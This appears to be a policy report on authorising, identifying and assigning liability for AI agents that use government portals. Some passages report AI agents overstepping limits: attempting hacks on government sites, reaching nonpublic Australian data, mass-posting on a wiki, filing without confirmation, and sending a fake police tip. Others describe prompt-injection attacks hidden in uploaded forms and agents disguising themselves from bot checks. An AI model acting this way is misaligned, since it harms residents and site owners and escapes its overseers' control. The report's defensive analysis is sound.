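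Other proposals are still internet drafts, working documents that lapse after six months unless someone renews or publishes them. A 2025 draft on AI agents acting on behalf of users would name the agent when the user is asked for consent and record that name in the token. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, discusses several others. Transaction Tokens would pass the details of an authorization along a chain of services and help ensure that authority shrinks at each step. The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant is mainly for businesses whose central login system can verify employees, so it would be of little use to a taxpayer at home.

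The post also mentions Rich Authorization Requests, which is already a published standard. It replaces the short scope label with a structured description, so a token can specify one return for one year instead of "manage returns."

A token can also leave a decision for the user to make later. Under an OpenID standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, an agent can request approval hours after the user gave the original instruction. The user gets a phone message describing the proposed action and approves or refuses it, while the agent continues with other work. In June 2026 an OpenID Foundation working group adopted a draft on the related problem of what a system should do when it cannot authorize an action until someone approves it (OpenID Foundation, 2026).

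### Verifiable credentials

In the OpenID Connect design, the identity provider takes part in every login, so it can track which services a person's agents use. If one government login were the identity provider, its operator could build a record of a resident's dealings with the tax office, the benefits agency and the courts.

Verifiable credentials could reduce that risk. A verifiable credential is a digitally signed document that its holder can show to any service without involving the issuer, much as a driver shows a license to a shop. The holder can reveal only part of it, such as permission to read one year's tax records but not a home address. South and colleagues consider credentials better for privacy but note that OpenID Connect has more mature software for renewing and revoking tokens. They expect a mix of the two to be most practical.

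SpruceID, which has a commercial interest in identity systems, including this proposal, told NIST that a credential could serve as a portable record of what an agent may do. To do more, the agent would have to ask a human or another authorized agent. For a tax return, it would have to ask the human, because a second agent cannot vouch for the return under penalty of perjury.

### A token for one tax return

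Suppose a tax office accepts returns from software and offers taxpayers this kind of token. A taxpayer wants an agent to draft a 2026 return but plans to confirm the final version personally. The token could be a JSON Web Token, which *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2026) describes as a set of claims that the issuer can sign, encrypt or both. It might contain the fields below.

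| Field | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Tax office's authorization server | Shows whose signature to check |
| Subject | Taxpayer 4471 | Identifies the person whose return it is |
| Actor | Agent 82, run by Example Agents Inc. | Identifies the software and the company behind it |
| Audience | Tax office's returns service | Makes the token invalid at any other service |
| Return | One individual income tax return, tax year 2026 | Excludes other years and other taxes |
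| Allowed actions | Read 2026 wage and interest records; create and edit one draft | Covers the preparation work |
| Needs confirmation | Submit the draft | Blocks filing until the taxpayer approves it |
| Passing on authority | Not allowed | Keeps other agents from using the token |
| Issued | March 10, 2027, 9:00 a.m. | Starts the 24 hours |
| Expires | March 11, 2027, 9:00 a.m. | Ends the agent's access |
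| Agent's key | Hash of the agent's public key | Makes a stolen copy useless without the matching private key |
| Token number | 7F31-09 | Lets the tax office revoke the token and trace its use |

The tax office, perhaps with help from software companies, would have to define the fields for the return, the allowed actions, the confirmation and the delegation of authority. The other fields have standard names. In this version the tax office signs the token after the taxpayer logs in and approves it, whereas under the three-token design the taxpayer would sign.

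At 10:15 a.m. the agent sends the returns service a request to enter $52,000 in wages on the draft. The service checks the token's signature, audience and expiry time, whether the taxpayer has revoked it, and whether the agent holds the matching private key. Editing the 2026 draft is allowed, so the service saves the figure and logs the taxpayer, the agent and the token number.

At 11:00 a.m. the agent tries to submit the return because it misread an instruction to "finish" it. The token is still valid and passes the same checks, but the service finds no confirmation from the taxpayer, so it refuses to file the return and returns a message identifying what is missing. If the agent had asked to amend the 2025 return, the service would have refused without offering a way to confirm.

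The tax office now sends a notice to the taxpayer's phone with the total income, the refund, the bank account for the refund and a link to the full return. The taxpayer reads the return and approves it with a fingerprint, and the tax office stores a hash of the approved draft. When the agent submits the return again, the service hashes it and files it only if the two hashes match. If the agent had replaced the bank account number after the approval, the hashes would differ and the service would reject the return.

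The taxpayer has to confirm by a route the agent cannot use, which may rule out a box in the browser or a texted code. A passkey that requires a fingerprint or face scan on a separate device is safer.

These checks also limit the damage from prompt injection, because they run on the tax office's computers and do not depend on the agent behaving well. Hidden text in a receipt might cause the agent to try to file at once, but the service would still reject the filing. The token does allow the agent to edit the draft, so the hidden text could cause it to enter a false deduction, which the taxpayer would have to notice.

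### Broad scopes and tired users

A token can only set limits that the agency's software recognizes. HMRC already uses OAuth to let accounting software file returns for value-added tax (VAT). Its developer documentation describes two scopes, one for reading VAT information and one for writing it. The writing scope lets the software submit a return, and a business's approval can last 18 months. A business that wants an agent to prepare a VAT return without filing it cannot set that limit through the scope, so it has to rely on the accounting software to stop the agent from filing.

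NIST notes that security teams have long struggled to keep permissions narrow even for human users. It expects agents to make the problem worse, because they can try many routes to a goal much faster than people.

Narrow permissions also have a drawback, because they require an agent to ask for approval often. NIST compares this to an attack in which criminals send a victim one login prompt after another until the victim taps "approve" to make the prompts stop. A user who gets too many requests from an agent can fall into the habit of approving them for the same reason. Each approval is then weak evidence that the user agreed to the action.

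One remedy is for the person to approve a plan for the whole task at the start, but that grants some permissions the agent may never need. The South paper for the OpenID Foundation describes this conflict but does not resolve it. Tax filing is one of the easier cases because an individual usually files one return a year. The worked token requires only two approvals, one at the start and one before filing. But someone who has spent the week approving an agent's purchases and emails may approve the tax return just as quickly, so the notice from the tax office should look nothing like the agent's routine prompts.

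### Agents that use other agents

The taxpayer's agent might hand a pile of receipts to a bookkeeping agent run by another company. The token does not let the first agent pass on its authority, so the bookkeeping agent cannot contact the tax office. But the token does let the first agent download the taxpayer's wage records, and it could then send a copy to the bookkeeping agent. The tax office would see only an ordinary download. The token controls only access to the tax office's system, so once the data has left, the taxpayer has to rely on privacy law and the provider's terms.

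If the tax office did let agents pass on authority, it would need to know that each new agent had no more authority than the one before. A single RFC 8693 token can record a chain of actors. The standard requires services to base access decisions on the current actor and to treat earlier actors only as information, so recording the chain does not by itself limit a new agent's authority.

South and colleagues suggest that the receiving agent reply with a precise list of the permissions it has inferred. The user or the first agent would then approve the list. If the first agent approves it, the record will be accurate, but no person will have decided to involve the second company.

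The tax office also has to know who runs the first agent. The OpenID Foundation paper warns that some systems let any software register itself, which creates large numbers of clients with no link to a real developer or company. A tax office could accept only registered agent providers, which would give it someone to contact after a bad filing. It would then need a separate process for people who run an agent on their own computer.

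### Portals built only for people

None of this works unless the portal has an API, an interface through which programs exchange requests. An agent that operates a web page through a browser sends only clicks and keystrokes, and the page has no way to receive a delegation token. South writes that such agents "bypass all traditional API-based authorization controls." A signal that only announces an agent would not solve this, because it would not specify what the user had allowed the agent to do.

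An agency with an old system could put a gateway in front of it. The OpenID Foundation paper describes one that checks an agent's detailed token and then connects to the old system with a credential that system accepts. The gateway would enforce the limits and keep the full log. A benefits agency could do this without replacing the software that calculates payments. Someone would still have to work out what each old screen does and which actions need the resident's confirmation.

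Even with a well-designed token system, an agent that can still log in with the taxpayer's password can avoid every limit in the token, including the confirmation before filing. NIST observes that for consumers the "secure path" must also be the "easy path," or people will keep sharing their credentials. Connecting an agent through a token would therefore have to take no more effort than approving a login in 1Password.

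### Permission without review

HMRC can learn little from a valid token about whether anyone reviewed a VAT return. It rejects a return unless the software submitting it sets a field called "finalised" to "true," which declares that the user has finalized the figures. HMRC also expects the software to show the user a legal declaration first. An agent operating that software could click through the declaration, and HMRC would receive the same token and the same "true" as it would from a careful bookkeeper.

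The separate confirmation in the worked example is better evidence because it ties the taxpayer's fingerprint scan to one exact version of the return. The tax office could also record whether the taxpayer opened the full return and how long it stayed on the screen. Those records might reveal that someone approved 30 pages in four seconds, but they could not prove that a slower reader understood the return or compared it with the source documents.

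Proof of permission would still help settle some disputes, such as whether a lawyer authorized a court filing. If the lawyer had given an agent a token that allowed only drafting and the agent filed a motion anyway, the token would be strong evidence that the lawyer had not authorized the filing. But a token that allowed the agent to file in any court case would count against a lawyer who had told it in the chat to wait. Courts would probably give the token considerable weight, so people would need to set its permissions as carefully as they would write a power of attorney.

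### NIST's work in 2026

NIST has published questions and advice about agent identity, but no standard for agents that members of the public use. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), issued in January, sought comments on the security of AI agents. In February Booth and colleagues proposed their project on identity and authorization, and NIST took comments on it until April 2. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference talk listing.

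The August blog post drew on those comments. It advised organizations to give each agent its own identifier and credentials, linked to the person or system operating it, and to replace long-lived tokens with short-lived, narrow ones. Its advice about consumers was more tentative, because businesses have little control over a customer's agent. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is studying how to give agents their own login credentials tied to a user's identity, but NIST described that work as in its early phases.

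In September NIST (2026) completed guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. Jadhav (2026) reported in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that they cover how federal agencies and cloud companies should issue, verify and revoke tokens. An agency that issued the token in the worked example would need those protections, but the guidelines deal with tokens in general and do not set up a way for taxpayers to authorize agents. A second blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October.

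The identity project had not started by mid-November. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NIST's cybersecurity center (NCCoE), included a summary of the comments and a new resource hub. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence," the term the page now uses for AI.) The center was still seeking advice on the project's scope and on whether to build a demonstration at all, and had not yet drafted a project description.

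### Government and private deployments

Governments already use many of the parts such a proof would need. HMRC's VAT service accepts OAuth tokens from commercial software. People on Medicare, the US health insurance program for older and disabled people, can use OAuth to let an app read their claims data. The SEC's filing system, EDGAR, uses tokens to identify a person each time software files a report. These systems can connect an app to an account, but they do not record whether an AI agent chose to make a particular request.

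PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported in August that Doug Cossa, an intelligence official, said the US government had no unified system for identifying AI agents across agencies. Individual agencies may be running their own trials.

Some private companies are further ahead. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards and gaps, reports that the payments company Block uses OAuth in production together with two standards that give software its own credentials. The survey calls this one of the first real-world tests of the approach. Block can set the rules for software it runs itself, but a tax office would have to deal with agents from many providers and with taxpayers unfamiliar with access tokens.

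## Should agents have to identify themselves?

Companies that run agents on their own servers should probably have to identify themselves to government portals. An agency that found a bad filing would then know which company to call, and OpenAI already signs its agent's requests. A rule covering every agent would be much harder to enforce, because an agent in the user's own browser can look exactly like its user. Identification also doesn't help honest users if the agency responds by locking them out.

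### Three things an identifier could reveal

Suppose a state benefits agency discovers 400 applications that list take-home pay where the form asks for gross pay. If the portal's log recorded that software had filled in those forms, the agency would suspect a software error rather than 400 separate mistakes by residents. If the log also recorded which provider ran the software, the agency could ask that company to fix it. To find out what went wrong with one resident's claim, the agency would need to know which instance, or running copy, of the agent had worked on it, so that the provider could find the record of that session.

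| What the agency learns | How it might learn it | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Software is acting | A box on the form or a label in the log | Whose software it is |
| Which provider runs it | A signature the portal checks against the provider's key | Which task or session the request belongs to |
| Which instance acted for which person | A number the provider can match to a user and a session | Whether the person read or approved the filing |

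Even the most detailed identifier would not show what the person allowed the agent to do, which is the purpose of a delegation token.

### What a full identifier would contain

Alan Chan, a researcher in AI governance, developed the idea of agent identifiers with colleagues in a series of papers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes a label that the company running an agent attaches to some of its outputs. The company has to decide which outputs carry the label, who can see it and how precisely it identifies the agent. On a tax portal, for example, the label might appear on submitted returns but not on every page view, and only the tax office might be able to read it.

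*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system an ID with a unique identifier and other attributes. These attributes could include certifications, a link to past incidents, or a system card, which is a developer's report on how its system works and behaves. An agency could use this information before anything went wrong, for example by accepting tax returns only from agents with a particular certification.

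An access token already identifies the software that uses it, but *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that an OAuth token cannot link one agent's activity at several organizations. The token also can't link an agent to the helper agents it creates. If an agent divided a tax return among three helpers, an agent ID could connect all of them to the original agent. It would also let someone stop one harmful agent without stopping the others.

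The papers do not require every party to see all of an agent's identifying information. A portal might receive only the provider's name and a number, while the provider keeps the record linking that number to a customer and a session. The agency would request the record when it had a reason to, perhaps with a subpoena. South and colleagues distinguish local identifiers, which work within one organization's systems, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. A local identifier and the provider's name would probably be enough for a benefits agency investigating a claim.

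### How a site checks a signed request

Websites have usually recognized software by its user-agent string or its network address. Anyone can copy the user-agent string. Addresses are harder to fake, but agent providers often rent them from cloud companies, so an address may not reveal who is using it.

Web Bot Auth, a protocol for signing automated traffic, avoids both problems. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, specify how it works:

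1. The agent provider creates a pair of digital keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its own website. OpenAI publishes one for ChatGPT agent, as Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* shows.
2. When the agent requests a page, its software uses the private key to sign at least the name of the site it is visiting and the address of the public key. It adds the time of signing, an expiry time and a code for the key it used.
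3. The portal checks whether it already has that provider's public key. If not, it fetches the key from the address in the request.
4. The portal tests the signature with the public key. Only someone with the matching private key could have made the signature, so a match ties the request to the address where the provider publishes its keys.
5. The portal marks the request as verified, invalid or unverified, and decides whether to let it in. "Unverified" covers cases where the portal could not finish the check, for example because the provider's website was down.

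A portal can also ask a visitor that hasn't signed to do so. An agency without the staff to do these checks can leave them to a company that filters its traffic.

Meunier and Major write that a valid signature doesn't prove that an agent is harmless or that anyone authorized its request. It also doesn't establish who is behind a web address. An agency can work out that OpenAI runs ChatGPT's website, but it can learn very little from an unfamiliar address's signature, and a provider can abandon one address and switch to another.

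The minimum signature also covers only the name of the site, not the page or the contents of a form. Suppose an agent signs a request to a tax portal at 9 a.m. with a 24-hour expiry, the longest that Meunier and Major recommend. Anyone who copied the signature, such as a dishonest employee of a company relaying the traffic, could attach it to a different request to the same portal until 9 a.m. the next day. They would still need a taxpayer's login to file anything, but the portal would log the request under the wrong provider. For filings, a portal should require a signature that covers the page and a hash of the form's contents, which the protocol allows.

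The signature also may not show whether a person or the AI was in control. OpenAI lets users take over its cloud browser for sensitive steps, and the browser presumably keeps signing requests while they type. If so, a signed tax return would be good evidence that the return came through OpenAI's browser, but it wouldn't show whether the agent or the taxpayer ticked the declaration.

### Standards and adoption

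Web Bot Auth is not yet an internet standard. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's standards, issued the first draft on September 1, 2026. The draft expires on March 5, 2027, unless the group updates it. Its two authors work for Google and for Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites. The IETF published the specification for the underlying method of signing web requests in 2024.

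Meta has also begun signing some of its Muse agent's requests, according to findings by the bot-detection company DataDome reported in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026). Meta started around October 12 without announcing it, and few requests carried a signature by the end of the month. About three weeks before the signing began, Amazon had blocked Muse and complained that it did not identify itself. The timing suggests a connection but does not prove one.

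These signatures identify the provider, not the customer. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) argues that websites therefore cannot see the person behind an agent. If one customer in a million misuses a site, its owner may have to either tolerate the abuse or block the whole agent. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, describes a partial remedy called a Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. A coalition of unnamed members is taking agent identity to the IETF. Cloudflare makes money from managing this kind of traffic, so it has an interest in the outcome.

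An identifying code for agents is less necessary for a government portal than for a shop with anonymous visitors, because the login already shows whose account is open. The code would mainly help the agency find the matching session in the provider's records.

### What agents disclose now

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey of current practice. It covers 30 prominent general-purpose agents (12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 business platforms) chosen from 95 candidates. Seven researchers recorded 45 pieces of information about each agent from company documents, websites and other public material, and another researcher checked every entry. The researchers did not test how the agents behaved. They gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes, but only four gave substantive replies.

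Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that 21 of the 30 agents disclosed by default that an AI was acting. Seven agents had published user-agent strings and network addresses that a website could check. Only one of the 30, ChatGPT Agent, cryptographically signed its requests. Six agents used strings like Chrome's and home or local network addresses, so that their traffic resembled a person's. The company Browser Use advertised that its agent could get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human."

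These figures cover what companies had documented by December 31, 2025. An agent with no documented disclosure might still identify itself, and an agent running in a user's own copy of Chrome may send Chrome's user-agent string simply because it is using Chrome. The index also predates Muse, which signs some of its requests, so ChatGPT Agent is no longer the only agent that signs. The overall pattern has not changed, though, and Staufer and colleagues suggest that governments may need to require disclosure because companies have not reported enough voluntarily.

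### Tracing agents without identifiers

On June 17, 2026, AI agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, apparently to look up school statistics. They also attempted a rudimentary hack, which failed. The public learned of this from outside researchers 100 days later.

No one has reported that this or the other US and Canadian incidents involved a user's personal account. The agents seem to have been answering research questions during training or testing, not doing tasks for customers. But the incidents show how much work it takes to identify an agent from the traces it leaves.

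Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) traced the activity for Transluce, a lab that studies AI behavior, in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*. They used public records from Arquivo, a Portuguese web archive, and urlquery, a service that scans web addresses for security threats. The requests to the Education Department matched a question about school counselors and race-related bullying in four states, which appears in one of Google's tests of web research. More than 10,000 of the requests contained a tag beginning with "oai," presumably for OpenAI. Of those, 99.6 percent used the combination of search settings needed to answer the question.

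Anyone can type "oai" into a web request, so the tag is only a clue. To identify OpenAI's agents, the researchers also had to consider the apparent task and what they knew about earlier agents. They also found 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada about divorce records from 1905 to 1911, including 13 apparent hacking attempts. The tactics and timing resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but the researchers did not confidently attribute the requests to OpenAI.

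They found no sign in these records that agents had obtained nonpublic information from the US or Canadian sites. In a more serious case, the Australian government disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorized access to nonpublic government information, according to Kovacs (2026) in *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data*. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026), a 48-hour study by the security company Asymmetric Security, examined the public evidence on the Australian activity and related cases. It could not rule out access to sensitive data because some records were erased or inaccessible.

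### How OpenAI's disclosure came about

OpenAI's disclosure about US government websites followed three weeks of outside investigation. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had written about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behavior, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

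Volunteers then used the wiki posts to look for the same agents elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, had his AI agent search for phrases the agents had reused and the odd names they had given themselves. He belongs to an online group that said it had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites.

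On September 23, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) linked attempted hacks on two data providers, one of them an Australian government health agency, to the agents from the wiki. The researchers based this on shared targets, tactics and timing. OpenAI had already confirmed that the wiki agents were its own, so the researchers had a known group to compare with.

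Transluce also found new details about agents on US government websites and reported them to OpenAI. On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed public information on two SEC websites and from the Census Bureau, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). The company said it had found no use of SEC credentials and no access to accounts or nonpublic information. It said its own continuing review had led to the discovery, so it is unclear how much Transluce contributed to the disclosure. The Education Department said it had found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases.

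Some cases remain unsolved, including one from October that Transluce's *Incident Investigations* describes as "Model and operator unknown." Another entry concerns models from companies other than OpenAI, including Grok 4.5, so a disclosure by OpenAI alone would not account for all of this activity.

A signature could have connected the Education Department requests to OpenAI the same day. But OpenAI would have had to sign traffic from agents in training and testing as well as from the product it sells, and any service relaying the requests would have had to pass the signature on.

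Outsiders would have even less evidence if an agent misused a resident's benefits account. Transluce and the volunteers relied on records that anyone could read, but no public archive contains a resident's logged-in session. With an identifier, the agency would at least know which provider to ask for records.

### Identified agents may be blocked

A site that can recognize agents can also block them, as Amazon could have done if Perplexity had identified Comet's agent. On Login.gov, an agent that identified itself while logging in would reveal that its user was breaking the rules. A provider that signed its agents' requests could therefore lose customers to one that did not.

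But agents that stay anonymous can be blocked too. ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a TechCrunch story, says ordinary anti-bot checks stop agents by accident, even on the website of Walmart, a partner. A site that could verify the agent could let it through. Meta, Walmart, Stripe and others have started developing an open standard for agents to communicate with businesses.

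An agency that wants agents to identify themselves will probably have to promise them some access in return. For example, it could allow identified agents to read records and prepare drafts, but let only the resident submit. Without a promise like that, requiring identification would effectively ban agents for honest users, including disabled residents who rely on them to fill in forms, while anyone willing to hide an agent could still use one.

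### Identifiers can be copied or left out

Signatures are much harder to copy than user-agent strings, but *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that IDs could be stolen. Web Bot Auth has no way to cancel a stolen key immediately. The provider can remove the key from its website, but each portal will accept the key until it refreshes its saved copy, which could take a day or longer.

Missing signatures are a bigger problem, because the protocol can't force anyone to sign. Most web requests are unsigned, and Meunier and Major caution that a site can't tell from a missing signature whether the visitor is a person or a program. Agents that run in users' own browsers or on their own computers are the most likely to leave requests unsigned. Behavioral checks like those Login.gov uses during identity proofing might detect a few of them.

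In *Know Your Agent* (2026), a briefing for leaders of public services and businesses, Tom Loosemore, a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital, accepts that some agents will be indistinguishable from customers. He recommends checking an agent's identity and permission when it provides them, and also limiting the action itself. The service could ask the person to confirm a consequential step beforehand, then send a receipt and offer a way to undo the change. If someone changes the bank account that receives a resident's benefits, the agency should confirm the change with the resident whether or not it has detected an agent.

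Those safeguards reduce the harm an unidentified agent can do, but identification is still useful. Signatures from the large providers would let agencies trace many faulty filings quickly and would protect the providers from impostors using their names.

### Identifiers can expose users

If an agent used the same identifier everywhere, anyone who could compare records from a tax office, a court and a clinic might link those belonging to the same person. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* also warns that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users.

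On a portal that requires a login, the agency already knows who the account holder is. If agents had to identify themselves, it would also learn that the person uses an AI agent, which might hint at a disability or lead a fraud team to look at the person's claim more closely. The agency would need to decide who could see this information and what they could use it for.

Identifying the provider doesn't have to expose the user, because all of a provider's customers can share one key. Meunier and Major advise against keys tied to particular people and against long-lived identifiers that are the same everywhere. A related proposal, *HTTP Signature-Key Header* (Hardt and Meunier, 2026), includes pseudonymous keys, which let a site verify a signature without learning the signer's name.

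If an agency needs to identify the instance, the provider could give each agency a different code for the same user, so that agencies could not match their records by comparing codes. Hashing alone does not prevent such matching, because the same name hashed the same way always produces the same code. A Hashed User ID would therefore need to vary from site to site. The provider would still see which portals its own cloud agent visits, whether or not it signs the requests.

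### What the law requires

Existing disclosure laws mainly protect people from mistaking software for a human. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that identifiers could help meet such duties. Article 50 would plausibly cover an agent that chats with a human caseworker. But an agent that fills in a web form is interacting with a computer, and an official who reads the form a week later is probably not interacting with the agent in the law's sense.

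California's bot disclosure law, in force since 2019, is narrower. It prohibits using a bot to communicate with someone in California with intent to mislead them about its artificial identity only when the purpose is to encourage a sale or influence a vote, so it doesn't cover using an agent to claim a benefit or file a tax return.

Court orders that require lawyers to disclose their use of AI come closer to what an agency would want. But the person filing must write the disclosure in a document, and the orders don't require the software to send a signal to the court's filing system.

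An agency could require agents to identify themselves by changing its filing rules or terms of use, without waiting for a new law on AI. The simplest way would be to ask on the form whether an AI agent had completed any part of it. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a US federal agency would generally need approval from the White House budget office to add this question. Some people would answer falsely, and an agent might tick the box without its user noticing. But the question would also reach people whose agents run in their own browsers, where the portal may have no signature to check.

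## Who should bear the loss when an agent gets it wrong?

Under current law and most providers' terms, the account holder bears most of the loss when an agent makes a mistake on a government portal. That seems fair if the account holder gave a bad instruction. It is harder to justify if the agent ignored a good instruction or obeyed text planted by a stranger, or if a thief stole the login from the provider. In those cases the provider was usually better able than the account holder to prevent the loss, and it holds most of the evidence.

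| Failure | Who could most easily have prevented it | Who has the records | Who can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent follows a bad instruction | The account holder | The account holder and the provider, who both have the chat | The account holder, or a professional's insurer |
| The agent exceeds a good instruction | The provider | Mainly the provider | The provider, if it is large or insured |
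| The agent obeys a prompt injection | The provider, and the agency for risky changes | The provider, plus whoever kept the planted text | The provider or the agency, since the attacker has usually vanished |
| A thief copies the provider's stored logins | The provider | The provider and the agency | A large provider, though a small one might go bankrupt |

### The agent follows a bad instruction

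Suppose a resident who earns $2,600 a month tells an agent to report a monthly income of $2,000 on a benefits application. The state overpays the resident by $150 a month for a year, then asks for the $1,800 back. The resident knew the right figure and received the money, so few people would argue that anyone else should repay it.

The provider seems more at fault if the resident also gave the agent payslips showing $2,600. Most people would expect a human helper to mention the mismatch, and a provider can design its agent to do the same.

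Errors are harder to classify when the instructions are vague. An agent told to "claim everything I'm entitled to" might claim housing support using a lease that ended in June. The resident will call that the agent's mistake, and the provider will call it a bad instruction. A rule that makes providers liable only when an agent departs from its instructions would produce many disputes like this one.

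### The agent exceeds a good instruction

A taxpayer asks an agent to prepare a return but not to file it, and the agent files it. The taxpayer could have denied the agent access to the account. Once the agent had access, its provider's design determined whether it would stop at a draft, unless the tax office required its own confirmation before filing. The provider also has the fullest log of the session, so the taxpayer may need evidence from the company they want to hold responsible.

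Public measurements of this failure are scarce and old. In January 2025, OpenAI published a system card for Operator, its first browser agent. The company had tested an early version without confirmation steps on 100 tasks of the kind users might choose. The agent made 13 mistakes that caused some trouble, and 5 of those were severe or irreversible, such as emailing the wrong person. OpenAI then trained it to ask for confirmation before risky actions. In a test of 607 tasks involving such actions, it did so about 92 percent of the time on average.

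Agents have changed too much since then for those figures to describe agents in December 2026, and OpenAI was not measuring government filings. More recent evidence consists of individual incidents rather than rates. Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

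### The agent obeys a prompt injection

A resident downloads a rent form and uploads it as proof of address. The form contains an instruction, in white text on a white page, for the agent to change the bank account that receives the resident's benefits. The resident cannot see the instruction, and whoever wrote it will be hard to find. *Delegating to Machines* (Mathews, Radke and colleagues, 2026) describes this trick and another in which one click on a link hijacks an AI browser.

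Anthropic has published some of the clearest measurements of how often attacks on agents succeed. In August 2025 it tested Claude's browser extension on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without the company's defenses and 11.2 percent with them. In November 2025 it reported a success rate of about 1 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 with newer defenses, even though the simulated attacker could adapt and try repeatedly. The tests differ, so the drop is only a rough measure of progress, and both predate the agents most people now use.

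If 100,000 agents read the same poisoned form and even 1 percent obeyed it, 1,000 residents could lose a payment. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams, would probably never be fully solved. The provider can reduce the risk, but the agency can stop this theft by checking with the resident before changing the bank account.

### A thief steals the stored logins

If a thief copies the customer logins that a provider stores, the losses come all at once. A thief who took a $4,000 tax refund from each of 50,000 customers would cause $200 million in losses. Meta could pay that amount, but a startup could not.

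A similar theft led to *Dittman v. UPMC*, which Pennsylvania's Supreme Court decided in 2018. Hackers had taken data on about 62,000 current and former employees of a hospital system, and criminals used some of it to file false tax returns. The court held that the employer had a duty to take reasonable care of the data, and that the employees could sue even though they had lost only money. Courts in some other states are less willing to allow such suits.

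The IRS generally pays identity theft victims the refund they were owed, so the Treasury absorbs much of the direct loss. But the Taxpayer Advocate Service reported in 2024 that victims were waiting nearly two years on average.

The provider's security logs should show what the thief copied, and the agency's logs should show where the later logins came from. The agency might struggle to tell those logins from ordinary ones if the customers' agents also connected from data centers.

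### A tool in the eyes of the law

Agency law determines when one person's acts bind another. If a nephew files a tax return that his aunt told him only to prepare, he has exceeded his actual authority. She might still be bound under the doctrine of apparent authority if she led the tax office to believe that he could file.

In legal terms, the aunt's AI agent is closer to a tool, like a calculator, than to her nephew. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, requires an agent to be a person. Its 2006 commentary calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them," even when they malfunction unexpectedly.

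Mathews and colleagues suggest that apparent authority could still matter, because an instruction sent through a customer's authenticated account looks genuine to the business receiving it. An agency could make the same argument about a filing, and in both cases the account holder would bear the loss.

A Canadian tribunal applied similar reasoning to a company in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to compensate him.

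Calling the agent a tool settles who is responsible to outsiders, but not who finally bears the loss. If a ladder collapses onto a passerby, the owner may have to pay the passerby and may then have a claim against the manufacturer. Similarly, an account holder who has to pay for an agent's mistake needs a legal way to recover the loss from the provider.

### The rules for electronic agents

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records without a person reviewing each step. AI agents fit that description well. The drafters, who finished the act in 1999, regarded such a program as its user's tool, but they foresaw software that might act autonomously and left courts free to adapt the definition.

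Under the act, electronic agents can form a contract even if no human has read its terms. The act extends to government business, so it could apply to a state benefits portal if both sides have agreed to deal electronically. Mathews and colleagues ask whether a merchant that accepts online orders has also agreed to deal with AI agents, and a state could object that it never agreed to that. Federal law governs federal portals.

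UETA also lets a person undo an error they made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent if the software gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must report the error promptly and must not have benefited from it. A resident who typed $26,000 instead of $2,600 on a portal with no review page might qualify.

The same mistake by the resident's own agent probably would not qualify, because the rule protects people from other people's software. Most portals also show a review page before submission, which probably counts as a chance to correct the error even if only the agent saw it.

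### Suing the provider

An account holder could claim that the provider was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care in designing or testing the agent. They could also bring a product liability claim for a defect in the product or a missing warning. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes that such a claim might reach the AI's developer, the company that deployed it or an intermediary, depending on what caused the harm.

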